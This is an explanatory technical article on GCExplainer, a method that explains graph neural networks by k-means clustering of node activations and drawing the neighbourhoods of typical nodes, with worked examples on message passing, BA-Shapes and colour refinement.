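# Explaining graph neural networks by clustering node activations and showing their neighbourhoods

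## What does a graph neural network compute, and what is there to explain?

A graph neural network (GNN) takes as input a graph, which is a set of items and the links between them. The items may be atoms linked by chemical bonds, or scientific papers linked by citations. For each item, the network computes a hidden vector, a list of numbers that depends on the item and its surroundings, and it makes its predictions from these vectors. The numbers are unlabelled, so a person cannot read them directly. One way to make sense of them is to sort the vectors into clusters and draw a few typical items from each cluster, along with the part of the graph around them. A person can then look at the drawings and say what the cluster stands for. *GCExplainer* (Magister, Kazhdan and colleagues, 2021) introduced this method, and *Encoding Concepts in Graph Neural Networks* (Magister, Barbiero and colleagues,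 2022) built the clustering step into the network itself.

### Message passing

A graph consists of nodes linked by edges. A node may also have features, which are numbers known in advance, such as those encoding which element an atom is or which words occur in a paper. Graphs are awkward input for a neural network because they vary in size and their nodes have no natural order. *Understanding Convolutions on Graphs* (Daigavane, Ravindran and Aggarwal, 2021) contrasts this with images, where every pixel has an absolute position. If a network read the table of edges row by row, renumbering the nodes could change its answer.

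GNNs avoid the problem by applying the same rule at every node. In each round, or layer, a node's new vector combines its old one with the sum or average of its neighbours' vectors. Sums and averages are the same in any order, so the numbering of the nodes doesn't affect the result. *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2017) recast several existing models for molecules as instances of this scheme, known as message passing.

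GCExplainer's experiments use a common version, the graph convolutional network (GCN), which comes from Kipf and Welling's *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (2016). For a single node $u$ the update is

$$h_u^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(W^{(l)} \sum_{v \in N(u)\cup\{u\}} \frac{h_v^{(l)}}{\sqrt{\tilde d_u\,\tilde d_v}}\right)$$

Here $h_u^{(l)}$ is the node's vector after $l$ rounds, which is its activation at that layer; many papers call it an embedding. At $l=0$ it is the node's features. $N(u)$ is the set of the node's neighbours. The sum also includes the node because Kipf and Welling add a link from every node to itself. $\tilde d_u$ is the number of neighbours plus one, and dividing by the square root keeps the sums from growing too large at nodes with many neighbours. Training adjusts the weight matrix $W^{(l)}$, which all nodes share. $\sigma$ is a simple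 nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

One round is easy to do by hand. Take four nodes in a row, A–B–C–D, give each the single feature 1, and set the weight to 1 as well. The end nodes have one neighbour, so $\tilde d = 2$; the middle nodes have two, so $\tilde d = 3$. Then:

- A becomes $1/\sqrt{2\cdot2} + 1/\sqrt{2\cdot3} = 0.50 + 0.41 = 0.91$
- B becomes $1/\sqrt{3\cdot2} + 1/\sqrt{3\cdot3} + 1/\sqrt{3\cdot3} = 0.41 + 0.33 + 0.33 = 1.07$

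By symmetry, C also becomes 1.07 and D becomes 0.91. All four nodes started out identical, and one round has separated the ends from the middles using only the shape of the graph. A and D are at opposite ends but have the same value because they occupy equivalent positions in the graph, and the clustering method depends on this behaviour.

We now raise A's feature from 1 to 2, keep everything else as it was, and run three rounds. The table gives the resulting change at each node.

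| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After round 1 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0 | 0 |
| After round 2 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0 |
| After round 3 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.06 |

The change travels one step per round, because a node's new vector depends only on vectors one step away, which depended in the previous round on vectors one step further out, and so on. After $L$ layers, a node's activation can therefore depend only on nodes up to $L$ steps away. This region is the node's receptive field.

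Only nodes in a node's receptive field can influence it, and some influence it more than others. In the last row of the table, A's feature affects A about six times as much as it affects D. William Hamilton's textbook chapter *The Graph Neural Network Model* gives a theorem that, in simple networks of this type, one node's influence on another after $K$ rounds is proportional to the probability that a $K$-step random walk from the first node ends at the second. Over many rounds, where a walk ends depends less on where it started, and the activations of all nodes become more similar. Hamilton calls this over-smoothing, and it is one reason to keep simple GNNs shallow. The networks in the GCExplainer experiments have between three and seven message-passing layers.

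### Labels for nodes and labels for graphs

In node classification, the network assigns a label to every node. One of Kipf and Welling's examples is Cora, a citation network of 2,708 papers and 5,429 links. The network trains on the labels of only 20 papers per class, then classifies other papers from their words and citations. The last layer turns each node's vector into a probability for each class, so a node's label follows directly from its activation.

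In graph classification, the network predicts one label per graph, such as whether a molecule causes mutations in a bacterium. It must first combine the activations of all the graph's nodes into a single vector, a step called pooling. According to Hamilton, a sum or mean is sufficient for small graphs. The GCExplainer networks instead take the maximum over all nodes at each position in the vector.

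Pooling discards information. For the row of four nodes above, the mean after one round is 0.99 and the maximum is 1.07, and we can't tell from either number how many end nodes there were or which nodes were neighbours. With vectors of 30 numbers, the maximum may combine values from as many as 30 different nodes. Magister, Norcliffe and colleagues (2026), in *Subgraph Concept Networks*, identify this as a limitation of explanations based on clusters of node activations, because those explanations describe the nodes, which pooling then obscures.

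### BA-Shapes, a graph with a known answer

On real data, nobody knows in advance what a correct explanation would look like. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) therefore introduced several artificial graphs with a planted pattern, or motif, and the work on clustering reused them. BA-Shapes comes up most often.

It starts from a random Barabási–Albert graph (hence "BA") of 300 nodes, which grows node by node, with new nodes more likely to link to those that already have many links. Ying and colleagues attach 80 "houses" to this base at random places. Each house is a square with a triangular roof and has five nodes: one top, two middle and two bottom. They then add 70 random edges across the whole graph of 700 nodes. The task is to label each node as base (300 nodes), top (80), middle (160) or bottom (160). A model that always predicted "base" would be right 43% of the time.

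The nodes have no features, so the label depends entirely on where a node sits. The number of links is not enough to determine the label, because top and bottom nodes both have two neighbours within the house. A top node is linked to two middle nodes, while a bottom node is linked to one middle node and the other bottom node. Any two nodes of a house are at most two steps apart. The GCN that Magister and colleagues trained on this graph has three message-passing layers, so the receptive field of any node in a house covers the whole house and a step beyond. The GCN computes 20 numbers per node at each of these layers and labels 95.6% of the test nodes correctly.

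The 70 random edges in BA-Shapes have 140 ends. If these fall evenly over the 700 nodes, each five-node house gets one on average, so a drawing of a house with a stray link is normal. The labels are based on the houses, but a network could in principle get them right from some smaller clue. An explanation that showed the full house would then match the data better than it matched the network.

### One prediction or many

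Anyone with a GNN's weights can print out every sum it computes, but an explanation must be short enough for a person to use. It can cover a single prediction or many at once. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, call an explanation local if it concerns the prediction for one data point, and global if it concerns a whole model, a class or a set of examples. Recent work on GNNs still makes this distinction, though *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) uses the terms instance-level and model-level.

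GNNExplainer is the standard local method. Suppose a network predicts from a social graph that a certain person will take up basketball. GNNExplainer searches that person's receptive field for a small subgraph, and a small set of features, that are most informative about this one prediction. The result might be a group of friends who all enjoy ball games. Ying and colleagues express "most informative" as mutual information:

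$$\max_{G_S}\; MI(Y,(G_S,X_S)) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G=G_S,\, X=X_S)$$

$Y$ is the predicted label, $G_S$ a candidate subgraph, $X_S$ the features of its nodes, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The trained network is fixed, so $H(Y)$ is constant, and the task is to find the subgraph that leaves the least uncertainty about the label when the network is given only that subgraph. A cap on the subgraph's size prevents the answer from being the entire receptive field.

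Trying every subgraph is impractical, since even 20 edges have more than a million subsets. Ying and colleagues give each edge a number between 0 and 1 that scales the messages passed along it. They adjust these numbers by gradient descent to keep the predicted label probable and the sum of the numbers small, then delete the edges with low values. They use a similar set of numbers to select the features.

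The answer holds for one node, and the next node needs a new search. The 80 top nodes of BA-Shapes therefore produce 80 separate subgraphs, and the reader has to work out what they have in common. Ying and colleagues propose summarising a class by picking a reference node whose vector lies near the class average, aligning the explanations of other nodes with it, and taking a kind of median. They do this with ten explanations in their appendix, but concede that the alignment is hard in practice because it is close to finding the largest subgraph that several graphs share, a problem with no known fast general algorithm.

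Magister and colleagues make this their main objection to GNNExplainer. The objection is fair for global explanations but doesn't apply to local ones, since a chemist who doubts the prediction for one molecule wants to know about that molecule. The class summary also fixes the groups in advance, one per class. If the network treats two kinds of bottom node differently, averaging over all bottom nodes will hide the difference, whereas clustering can separate the two kinds where their activation vectors differ.

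### What counts as a concept

Ideally, each cluster corresponds to a concept, a pattern that many inputs share and that a person can recognise and name. Ghorbani and colleagues say that a concept is hard to define precisely, so they set three requirements for one instead.

The first is meaningfulness. An example of the concept should mean something on its own, and roughly the same thing to different people. An image patch showing a wheel meets this requirement, but a single pixel doesn't. The second is coherence, which requires the examples of one concept to look alike and to look different from examples of other concepts. The third is importance, which requires the concept to be necessary for correctly predicting the class. Importance needs separate evidence, because a set of pictures can look meaningful and coherent to people but play no part in the model's predictions.

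Their method for images, Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE), is designed to meet all three without human labelling. It takes 50 images of one class, say police vans, and cuts each into segments at three levels of detail, with 15, 50 and 80 segments per image. Each segment is resized to the size of a full image and fed to the trained network, which produces a hidden vector for it. The k-means algorithm then sorts these vectors into 25 clusters, each centred on the average of its vectors. ACE keeps the 40 segments nearest to each centre and discards clusters that come from only one or a few images. The remaining clusters might include one of tyres and one of police logos. ACE scores each cluster's importance with an earlier technique, TCAV, which nudges the hidden vectors of the class's images towards the cluster's examples and measures the share of images for which the class prediction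 gets stronger.

Ghorbani and colleagues checked each demand. Thirty people picked the odd one out among six image segments, and they were right 99% of the time with ACE's clusters and 97% with human-labelled concepts. When people described a cluster in one word, 56% on average chose the most common word or a synonym, which is decent agreement but leaves much room for different readings. To test importance, the researchers removed the five top-scoring concepts from images, and the network then misclassified more than 80% of the images it had previously got right. Some of the concepts were surprising. The most important one for basketball was the players' jerseys rather than the ball, and the researchers found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training images they checked.

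GCExplainer applies the clustering step of this procedure to graphs. It needs no segmentation because a graph is already divided into nodes, and message passing has already mixed information about each node's surroundings into its activation. It also clusters the nodes of all classes together, whereas ACE works on one class at a time. ACE could draw on earlier evidence that distances in the hidden space of image networks track how similar images look to people, but that evidence does not cover graph nodes. GCExplainer also has no equivalent of the TCAV step. Instead, it measures a concept's contribution to a class by counting how many of the class's nodes fall into the concept's cluster.

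## How does the method get from hidden activations to pictures?

GCExplainer, which Magister and colleagues published in July 2021, works on an already trained network without changing its weights. Anyone with access to the network's layers can implement it.

### Recording the activations

Magister and colleagues run the trained network once over the whole dataset and save a copy of each layer's output. To do this, they attach a hook to each layer. A hook is a small function that PyTorch, the software library they used to build their models, runs whenever the layer produces output. For BA-Shapes, the last message-passing layer outputs a table with 700 rows, one per node, and 20 columns. If the dataset has many graphs, all their nodes go into the same table. Mutagenicity, a set of 4,337 molecules with about 30 atoms each, gives roughly 130,000 rows.

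An implementer can record the activations before or after the nonlinear function $\sigma$ replaces negative numbers with zero. If the program applies $\sigma$ as a separate step after the layer, a hook on the layer captures the numbers before $\sigma$. This choice changes the distances between nodes, and so may change the clusters.

GCExplainer clusters the activations of the last message-passing layer, on the grounds that later layers represent the nodes better and so give cleaner clusters. Another argument for using this layer in node classification is that the network computes each node's label directly from that node's activation, so the activation must contain everything the network uses to label the node.

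The last layer can still miss things. In *Concept Graph Convolutions*, Magister and Liò (2026) built a network that forms clusters after every layer and trained a three-layer version on Mutagenicity. They found a cluster for the NO₂ group, which chemists associate with mutagenic molecules, at the second layer but not at the third. They suggest that the third layer's larger receptive field obscured such a small group. GCExplainer was built for a different kind of network, but the result is a good reason to look at earlier layers too, especially since the hooks have already recorded their activations.

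The method clusters the rows as they are. Magister and colleagues advise against compressing them to fewer columns first, because compression loses information. Clustering does not use the labels or links of the graph, so two nodes at opposite ends of a graph, or in two different molecules, fall into the same cluster if their vectors are close enough.

### Clustering with k-means

The k-means algorithm divides the nodes into $k$ clusters, where the user chooses $k$. It looks for the division that makes this total as small as possible:

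$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\;\sum_{i\in C_j}\lVert h_i-\mu_j\rVert^2$$

Here $h_i$ is the activation of node $i$ at the chosen layer, $C_j$ is the $j$-th cluster, and $\mu_j$ is its centroid, the average of the activations in it. The double bars stand for ordinary straight-line distance. Checking every possible division would take far too long, so the algorithm improves a rough guess:

1. Pick $k$ starting centroids, for instance the activations of $k$ random nodes.
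2. Assign every node to its nearest centroid.
3. Move each centroid to the average of the nodes assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no node changes cluster.

Neither assigning nor averaging can increase the total. When a node switches to a nearer centroid, its own term shrinks. For the averaging step, take any point $c$ as a candidate centre for cluster $C_j$, which has $|C_j|$ nodes. Then

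$$\sum_{i\in C_j}\lVert h_i-c\rVert^2=\sum_{i\in C_j}\lVert h_i-\mu_j\rVert^2+|C_j|\,\lVert c-\mu_j\rVert^2$$

and the last term is zero only when $c$ is the average. Since the total never rises and there are only finitely many ways to divide the nodes, the process has to stop.

K-means may not stop at the best division. The 1967 paper that named it, MacQueen's *Some Methods for Classification and Analysis of Multivariate Observations*, says only that the variance within the clusters "tends to be low", and bases this mainly on intuition.

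### Six nodes by hand

Suppose a network computes two numbers per node, and six nodes have the activations (1,1), (1,2), (2,1), (8,8), (9,8) and (8,9). We number the nodes 1 to 6 and set $k=2$. To show how the algorithm recovers from a bad start, we place the starting centroids on nodes 1 and 2, which belong in the same cluster.

Node 3 is closer to node 1, while nodes 4, 5 and 6 are all slightly closer to node 2. The first clusters are therefore {1, 3} and {2, 4, 5, 6}, which is clearly wrong. Their averages are (1.5, 1) and (6.5, 6.75). Node 2 is now 1.1 from the first centroid and 7.3 from the second, so it switches. The clusters become {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, with centroids

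$$\mu_1=\left(\tfrac{1+1+2}{3},\tfrac{1+2+1}{3}\right)=(1.33,\,1.33),\qquad \mu_2=\left(\tfrac{8+9+8}{3},\tfrac{8+8+9}{3}\right)=(8.33,\,8.33)$$

Another round changes nothing, so the algorithm stops. The total was 72.25 after the first averaging step and is now 2.67.

| Node | Activation | Distance to own centroid | Distance to other centroid | Place in drawing order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1,1) | 0.47 | 10.37 | first |
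| 2 | (1,2) | 0.75 | 9.69 | tied second |
| 3 | (2,1) | 0.75 | 9.69 | tied second |
| 4 | (8,8) | 0.47 | 9.43 | first |
| 5 | (9,8) | 0.75 | 10.16 | tied second |
| 6 | (8,9) | 0.75 | 10.16 | tied second |

GCExplainer would draw node 1 first for one cluster and node 4 first for the other. The rest follow in either order.

### Different runs, different clusters

For these six nodes and $k=2$, any two nodes used as starting points give the same clusters. With $k=3$, the result depends on the starting points, because one of the two groups has to split and four splits are equally good, each with a total of 1.83. Each split leaves one node on its own, which can be node 2, 3, 5 or 6.

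A run can also get stuck at a worse grouping. If node 1 is on its own and nodes 2 and 3 are together, the total is 2.33. Nodes 2 and 3 are each 0.71 from their centroid, (1.5, 1.5), and 1.0 from node 1, so neither switches and the algorithm stops.

The usual remedy is to run k-means several times and keep the run with the lowest total. Magister and colleagues used the scikit-learn library for the clustering. It has a setting for the number of runs, and its documentation recommends restarts because the algorithm "falls in local minima". Restarts help avoid bad solutions but give no basis for choosing between equally good ones. Fixing the random starting point makes a result repeatable but doesn't show whether another start would give the same clusters. Cluster numbers are also arbitrary, so the cluster of house tops may be number 3 in one run and number 7 in the next.

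Magister and colleagues report small differences of this sort on Reddit-Binary, a dataset of online discussion threads. With 20 clusters, cluster membership predicted the label with accuracies of 0.948, 0.938 and 0.940 at three settings that differed only in the radius of the drawings, which does not affect the clusters. The researchers attribute the differences to k-means. However, runs with 30 and 40 clusters gave almost exactly the same three accuracies in the same order. Random starts are unlikely to produce that pattern, so something else that changed along with the radius may be partly responsible.

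### Drawing the neighbourhoods

A centroid is an average, and usually no real node matches it. No node in the example above has the activation (1.33, 1.33), so there is no neighbourhood to draw for it. GCExplainer instead shows the neighbourhoods of the five nodes in each cluster that are closest to the centroid. With ten clusters on BA-Shapes, a reader sees the neighbourhoods of at most 50 of the 700 nodes.

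For each of these nodes, the program collects the node's neighbours in the graph, then their neighbours, and so on for $n$ rounds, and keeps all the links among the collected nodes. The result is the neighbourhood subgraph, and $n$ is the display radius. Magister and colleagues colour the clustered node green and the nodes around it pink. The drawing can also show node features, such as the chemical symbol of each atom.

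The radius $n$ strongly affects what a person can recognise. For a bottom node of a house in BA-Shapes, if we ignore links that leave the house, the drawing at $n=1$ contains only that node, the other bottom node and one middle node, joined in a row. At $n=2$ it also contains the second middle node and the top, which complete the house. For a top node, the drawing is a triangle at $n=1$ and the whole house at $n=2$. The two drawings at $n=2$ differ only in the position of the green node, which shows whether the cluster represents bottom nodes or top nodes.

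In *Encoding Concepts in Graph Neural Networks*, Magister and colleagues defend this display by saying that it accounts for the receptive field. Strictly speaking, this argument supports setting $n$ to the number of layers, which the 2021 experiments don't always do. The BA-Shapes network has three layers but the preferred drawings have $n=2$, so a node three steps away can affect the activation without appearing in the picture. If $n$ is larger than the number of layers, the picture includes nodes that cannot have affected the activation. Magister and Liò avoid both problems by matching the radius to the depth of the layer.

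Even with a matching radius, the drawing shows everything inside it, including parts that hardly influenced the activation. Unlike GNNExplainer, GCExplainer doesn't pick out the relevant part, so the reader has to find it by comparing the five examples.

This comparison works best when the examples come from different places, but they may not. For one cluster in BA-Grid, an artificial graph with planted 3-by-3 grids, four of the five drawings have two green nodes, because a grid is symmetrical and two of its nodes occupy equivalent positions. Magister and Liò show a cluster whose three drawings all come from one graph, and they conclude that the concept is rare. They print the graph's number above each drawing, so readers can see when drawings come from the same graph.

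The display has changed little since 2021. Magister and Liò still use it, with orange for the clustered nodes and blue for the rest. Magister and colleagues also use it in *Subgraph Concept Networks*, though they list it among their method's minor limitations. For clusters of whole subgraphs, they draw the full graph instead and colour each node by how strongly it belongs to the subgraph.

### Explaining a single node

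A user can also ask about a single node. The program looks up the node's cluster, which requires no new search. It can then draw either the nodes nearest the cluster's centroid or the nodes whose activations are nearest to that of the chosen node.

The examples near the centroid illustrate what the cluster as a whole stands for. They are the same for every node in the cluster and usually don't include the node the user asked about. The examples near the node begin with the node itself, followed by the nodes the network represents most similarly. Magister and colleagues included this second set to show variation within a cluster in case the user has chosen $k$ badly.

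On BA-Shapes, the two displays agree. For node 514, the top of a house, both show a house and the link that attaches it to the base graph. They differ a little for a node in Tree-Grid, a binary tree with grids attached. The example at the centroid is a grid with its middle node highlighted, while the examples near the node itself are more varied. Magister and colleagues attribute the variety to random links and consider "middle node of a grid" a sufficient explanation.

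The gap can be much wider. If we add a node 7 with activation (4,4) to the six nodes and keep the two centroids where they are, it is 3.77 from the first centroid and 6.13 from the second, so it joins nodes 1, 2 and 3. A user who asks about node 7 and gets the examples near the centroid sees node 1 first and may take it as a fair picture of node 7. But node 7 is five times as far from the centroid as any other member of the cluster, and is there only because k-means assigns every node to a cluster. The other display starts with node 7's own neighbourhood, so the user can see if it looks nothing like the drawings that follow. Printing the distances next to the drawings would make the problem easier to spot.

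An outlier can also change which nodes count as typical. If node 7 is included in the clustering from the start, the first centroid moves to (2,2). Nodes 2 and 3 are then 1.0 away and node 1 is 1.41 away, so node 1 goes from being the closest node to the third closest.

### What the user decides

The user chooses the settings, and the algorithm assigns nodes to clusters, computes the centroids, and produces the ranking and the drawings. The user also supplies the names. Some settings take much less work to change than others.

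| Setting | Value for BA-Shapes | What to redo after a change |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | last of three message-passing layers | clustering, drawings and names |
| Number of clusters, $k$ | 10 | clustering, drawings and names |
| Display radius, $n$ | 2 | drawings, and names if the pattern looks different |
| Examples per cluster | 5 | drawings |

None of these changes requires retraining the network or running it again. The time for k-means grows in proportion to the number of nodes, clusters and rounds, and Magister and colleagues ran all their experiments on one machine with an eight-core processor. A user can therefore try many settings in one sitting. If a cluster seems to mix two patterns, a larger $k$ may separate them, and if the drawings are too crowded to read, a smaller $n$ will show less of each neighbourhood. Magister and colleagues also provide scores to guide these choices, but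 they leave the user to make the final decision by judging the drawings.

Naming a cluster also takes judgement and knowledge that isn't in the pictures. In one BA-Shapes cluster, the drawings show houses with a bottom node in green, and two of the five have an extra link. Magister and colleagues disregard these links because they know the graph contains random edges. They also leave clusters of base-graph nodes out of their figure because they hope to find the houses. A chemist looking at clusters of atoms doesn't know in advance which structures to look for or which links are random. Before naming a cluster, the chemist has to decide whether an extra bond in two of five drawings is noise or a sign that the cluster contains two kinds of atom.

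## Why would nodes with similar surroundings end up close together?

A person who names a cluster from its drawings assumes that nodes with nearby activations have similar surroundings. K-means cannot test this assumption because it uses only the activations. Part of the assumption follows mathematically from message passing, and the rest depends on the network's architecture and what the network learned.

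### Computation trees

A node's receptive field contains every node that can influence its activation. Its $L$-step computation tree shows the routes by which they do so. The node is at the root, its neighbours are below it, all the neighbours of each of these are below that, and so on for $L$ steps. The same node can appear many times. In the row A–B–C–D, the two-step tree of A has B below A, and then A and C below B. A appears again because part of its old vector comes back to it through B.

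If two nodes have the same $L$-step tree, with the same features in matching places, most GNNs give them exactly the same activation after $L$ rounds, whatever the weights. This follows from a link between GNNs and the Weisfeiler-Leman test of 1968, also known as colour refinement, which checks whether two graphs could have the same structure. *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) and *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Neural* (Morris, Ritzert and colleagues, 2018) established this link independently.

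Colour refinement starts by giving nodes the same colour if they have the same features. In each round, every node gets a new colour that depends on its old one and on the colours of its neighbours:

$$c^{(t)}(v)=\mathrm{HASH}\Big(c^{(t-1)}(v),\ \{\!\{c^{(t-1)}(u) : u\in N(v)\}\!\}\Big)$$

The double braces mean that repeats count, so two red neighbours are not the same as one. HASH assigns a new colour to each distinct combination. A node's colour after $t$ rounds therefore represents its $t$-step computation tree.

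Morris and colleagues prove that two nodes with the same colour after $t$ rounds have the same activation at layer $t$. Geerts, Mazowiecki and Pérez (2020) give a short round-by-round proof in *Let's Agree to Degree*. At the start, nodes with the same colour have the same features. Suppose the claim holds up to some round, and two nodes share a colour after the next one. Then they also shared a colour in the earlier round, and we can pair up their neighbours so that each pair did too. By assumption, nodes that shared a colour had equal activations, so the paired neighbours send equal messages. The sums of the messages are therefore equal, and so are the two nodes' new activations.

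Geerts and colleagues show that a GCN, the type of network used in the GCExplainer experiments, can be one round ahead of colour refinement. A GCN divides each message by a number that depends on how many links the sender and receiver have, so it uses link counts from the start. Colour refinement only picks them up in its first round. Take five nodes in a row, A–B–C–D–E, all with the feature 1. After one round of colour refinement, B and C have the same colour because both have two neighbours. After one GCN round with the weight set to 1, B has the value 1.07 and C has 1.00, because B's neighbour A has only one link. To guarantee equal activations in a three-layer GCN, two nodes therefore need the same colour after four rounds.

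### Colour refinement on a house

In BA-Shapes, two rounds can separate the top, middle and bottom nodes of a house with no outside links. The nodes have no features, so they all start with the same colour, and the first round separates them by their number of links. The two middle nodes have three links each, and the top and bottom nodes have two. The second round separates the top from the bottom, because both neighbours of the top node have three links, while each bottom node has one neighbour with three and one with two. Further rounds change nothing, because the left and right sides of the house are mirror images.

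We now link one of the middle nodes to a node in the base graph that has eight links in total. We call the side of the house with this link the near side. The table gives each node's number of links, which determines its colour after round 1, and its neighbours' numbers of links, which matter in round 2.

| Node | Links, house alone | Neighbours' links, house alone | Links, house attached | Neighbours' links, house attached |
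|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 2 | 3, 3 | 2 | 3, 4 |
| Near middle | 3 | 2, 2, 3 | 4 | 2, 2, 3, 8 |
| Far middle | 3 | 2, 2, 3 | 3 | 2, 2, 4 |
| Near bottom | 2 | 2, 3 | 2 | 2, 4 |
| Far bottom | 2 | 2, 3 | 2 | 2, 3 |

The extra link separates the two middle nodes in round 1 and the two bottom nodes in round 2, so all five nodes of the house now have different colours. A network with three layers can in principle do the same, even though the labels don't distinguish the near side from the far side.

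Magister and colleagues found this distinction in their clusters for BA-Shapes, where two of the ten differ in whether the link to the base graph is on the near or far side of the highlighted node. They also drew up a checklist of eight roles, consisting of the five in the table and the top, middle and bottom of a house without the link. K-means on the raw activations recovered at most five of the eight in any one layer. Colour refinement sets an upper limit on what the clusters can show, and a trained network may stay well below it.

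### Different surroundings, same activation

The theorem doesn't work in reverse, so nodes with equal activations can have different surroundings. For example, in a ring of six nodes and in a triangle, both without features, every node has two neighbours, each of which has two neighbours, and so on, so all nine computation trees are the same. In a GCN, $\tilde d=3$ at every node, and the update adds three equal terms of $h/3$, which gives back $h$, so all nine nodes have the same activation after any number of layers.

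However, drawings with a display radius of 1 show a node in the ring as the middle of a row of three and a node in the triangle as part of a closed triangle. No value of $k$ can separate these nodes, because their vectors are identical, though a reader who found both in one cluster might conclude that $k$ was too small.

This also happens in molecules. Decalin consists of two six-membered carbon rings that share a side, and bicyclopentyl of two five-membered rings joined by a bond. Each has ten carbon atoms. Two of them, the junction atoms, are bonded to each other and have three carbon neighbours each, and the other eight have two. If we start at a junction atom and step to one of those eight, we pass four of them along the ring before we reach a junction atom again. In decalin this is the other junction atom, and in bicyclopentyl it is the one we started from. The computation trees are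 the same either way, and the hydrogens match too, so a GNN that receives only the elements and bonds can't distinguish the molecules. With a display radius of 2, the drawing around a junction atom shows a closed ring for bicyclopentyl but none for decalin.

Training can also merge nodes that colour refinement separates. Morris and colleagues prove that some choice of weights keeps all the colours apart, but training doesn't specifically favour those weights. Suppose the task was only to tell house nodes from base nodes, and every base node had more than four links. A network could solve this by giving each node its number of links minus four, or zero if that is negative. All five nodes of the attached house would get 0, so clustering would put them together.

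Such a merged cluster correctly shows that this network's activations don't distinguish the roles. The houses in the drawings are not evidence that the network recognised houses, because it only counted links.

### From identical trees to similar trees

Colours are either the same or different, so the exact theorem is nearly useless on its own in BA-Shapes. If one house is attached to a base node with eight links and another to a base node with nine, their near middle nodes have different colours after two rounds, and the difference soon spreads to the rest of the house. K-means needs a weaker but broader guarantee that similar trees lead to similar activations. Xu and colleagues left open how close together the activations would be.

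Chuang and Jegelka (2022), in *Tree Mover's Distance*, supply part of the answer. They first define a distance between two computation trees:

$$\mathrm{TD}(T_a,T_b)=\lVert x_a-x_b\rVert+w\cdot\min_{\text{pairings}}\ \sum_{\text{pairs}}\mathrm{TD}(\text{subtree of }a,\ \text{subtree of }b)$$

The first term is the difference between the features at the two roots. For the second, we pair up the subtrees below the roots so that the total distance between pairs is as small as possible, measuring each pair by the same rule down to the bottom of the trees. If one root has fewer subtrees, we fill the gaps with blank trees, which have a single node with all features set to zero. The weight $w$ controls how much the lower levels count, and can vary with depth.

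For the attached house we can work this out by hand. Give every node the feature 1, set $w=1$ and use two-step trees. The near bottom node has neighbours with two and four links, and the far bottom node has neighbours with two and three. The cheapest pairing leaves one node unmatched at the lowest level, at a cost of 1. Comparing the top in the same way gives:

| Pair | Distance |
|---|---|
| Near bottom and far bottom | 1 |
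| Top and near bottom | 1 |
| Top and far bottom | 2 |

By this measure, the near bottom node is as similar to the top as it is to the other bottom node. But the two bottom nodes share a label, and the top has its own. The network therefore has to learn to keep the difference between the near bottom node and the top, while it can ignore the equally large difference between the two bottom nodes. Message passing alone would not produce neat clusters of tops and bottoms.

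Random links have an even larger effect. If we link the far bottom node to a second base node with eight links, its tree gains a neighbour with eight nodes below it, and the bottom node moves a distance of 9. A GCN reduces this shift because it scales down messages from nodes with many links. A person looking at the drawing would probably still see a bottom node with a stray link.

To compare whole graphs, Chuang and Jegelka pair up the trees of all their nodes in the cheapest way and add up the distances. This total is the tree mover's distance (TMD). They then prove a bound for the graph isomorphism network (GIN), a GNN that adds up the neighbours' vectors without scaling them. If $f(G)$ is the output of a GIN with $L$ layers for the graph $G$, then with suitable weights $w$

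$$\lvert f(G_a)-f(G_b)\rvert\ \le\ K_1K_2\cdots K_{L+1}\cdot\mathrm{TMD}(G_a,G_b)$$

Here $K_l$ is the largest factor by which the learned function in layer $l$ can stretch a distance, and the last factor belongs to the function that produces the output.

The theorem concerns whole graphs, but the reasoning for one layer also applies to single nodes. A GIN computes a node's new vector by applying a learned function to the sum of the old vectors of the node and its neighbours. Pair up the neighbours of nodes $u$ and $v$, with a zero vector for any that are missing. Then

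$$\lVert h_u^{(l)}-h_v^{(l)}\rVert\ \le\ K_l\Big(\lVert h_u^{(l-1)}-h_v^{(l-1)}\rVert+\sum_i\lVert h_{u_i}^{(l-1)}-h_{v_i}^{(l-1)}\rVert\Big)$$

where $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the $i$-th pair. If the two nodes and their neighbours were close before the layer, the two nodes stay fairly close after it.

Both inequalities set only an upper limit. Nodes with a small tree distance must have close activations, but nodes with a large tree distance can also have close or even identical ones. For example, if every weight in a network is zero, all graphs get the same output and the inequality still holds. Two nodes in the same cluster may therefore have very different trees.

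The upper limit can also be loose. If each of three layers can stretch distances fivefold, a small difference between two trees can grow up to 125-fold. Training uses this stretching to separate the top node from the near bottom node, but it can also enlarge a difference that a person would consider trivial.

Chuang and Jegelka also tested how closely the outputs of trained networks follow the TMD. They trained GINs on MUTAG, a set of 188 molecules, and compared random pairs. The TMD between two molecules correlated strongly with the difference between their outputs. An earlier graph distance, which compares averaged node vectors instead of whole trees, barely correlated with it. This supports the choice to compare computation trees. However, the test used outputs for whole graphs, and a tendency across random pairs doesn't guarantee that the five nodes nearest a centroid have similar trees.

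### What the architecture can separate

The rule for combining neighbours also limits which clusters can exist. A sum can preserve the exact number of neighbours of each kind. A mean preserves only the proportions, so a node with one red and one green neighbour looks the same as a node with two of each. A maximum preserves only which kinds of neighbour are present.

Without features, a network that uses the mean cannot distinguish nodes. All nodes start with the same vector, and the average of identical vectors is that same vector, so every node has the same activation after the first layer and, by the same argument, after every later one. Xu and colleagues confirmed this on Reddit discussion threads in which every node had the same feature. Networks that used the mean scored 50.0% on a task with two classes and 20.0% on one with five, the same as guessing. Their GIN, which uses the sum,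 scored 92.4% and 57.5%. Giving each node its number of links as a feature raised the mean-based network to only 71.2% on the two-class task.

Xu and colleagues call one of the failing networks a GCN, which seems to contradict the 95.6% accuracy of the GCN that Magister and colleagues trained on BA-Shapes. The only difference is that Xu and colleagues' version takes a plain mean, while the other uses Kipf and Welling's formula, which divides by $\sqrt{\tilde d_u\tilde d_v}$. The resulting weights usually don't add up to one, so a node's number of links affects its activation. That is why the ends and middles of the row A–B–C–D separated after one round, whereas with a plain mean all four nodes would have stayed at 1.

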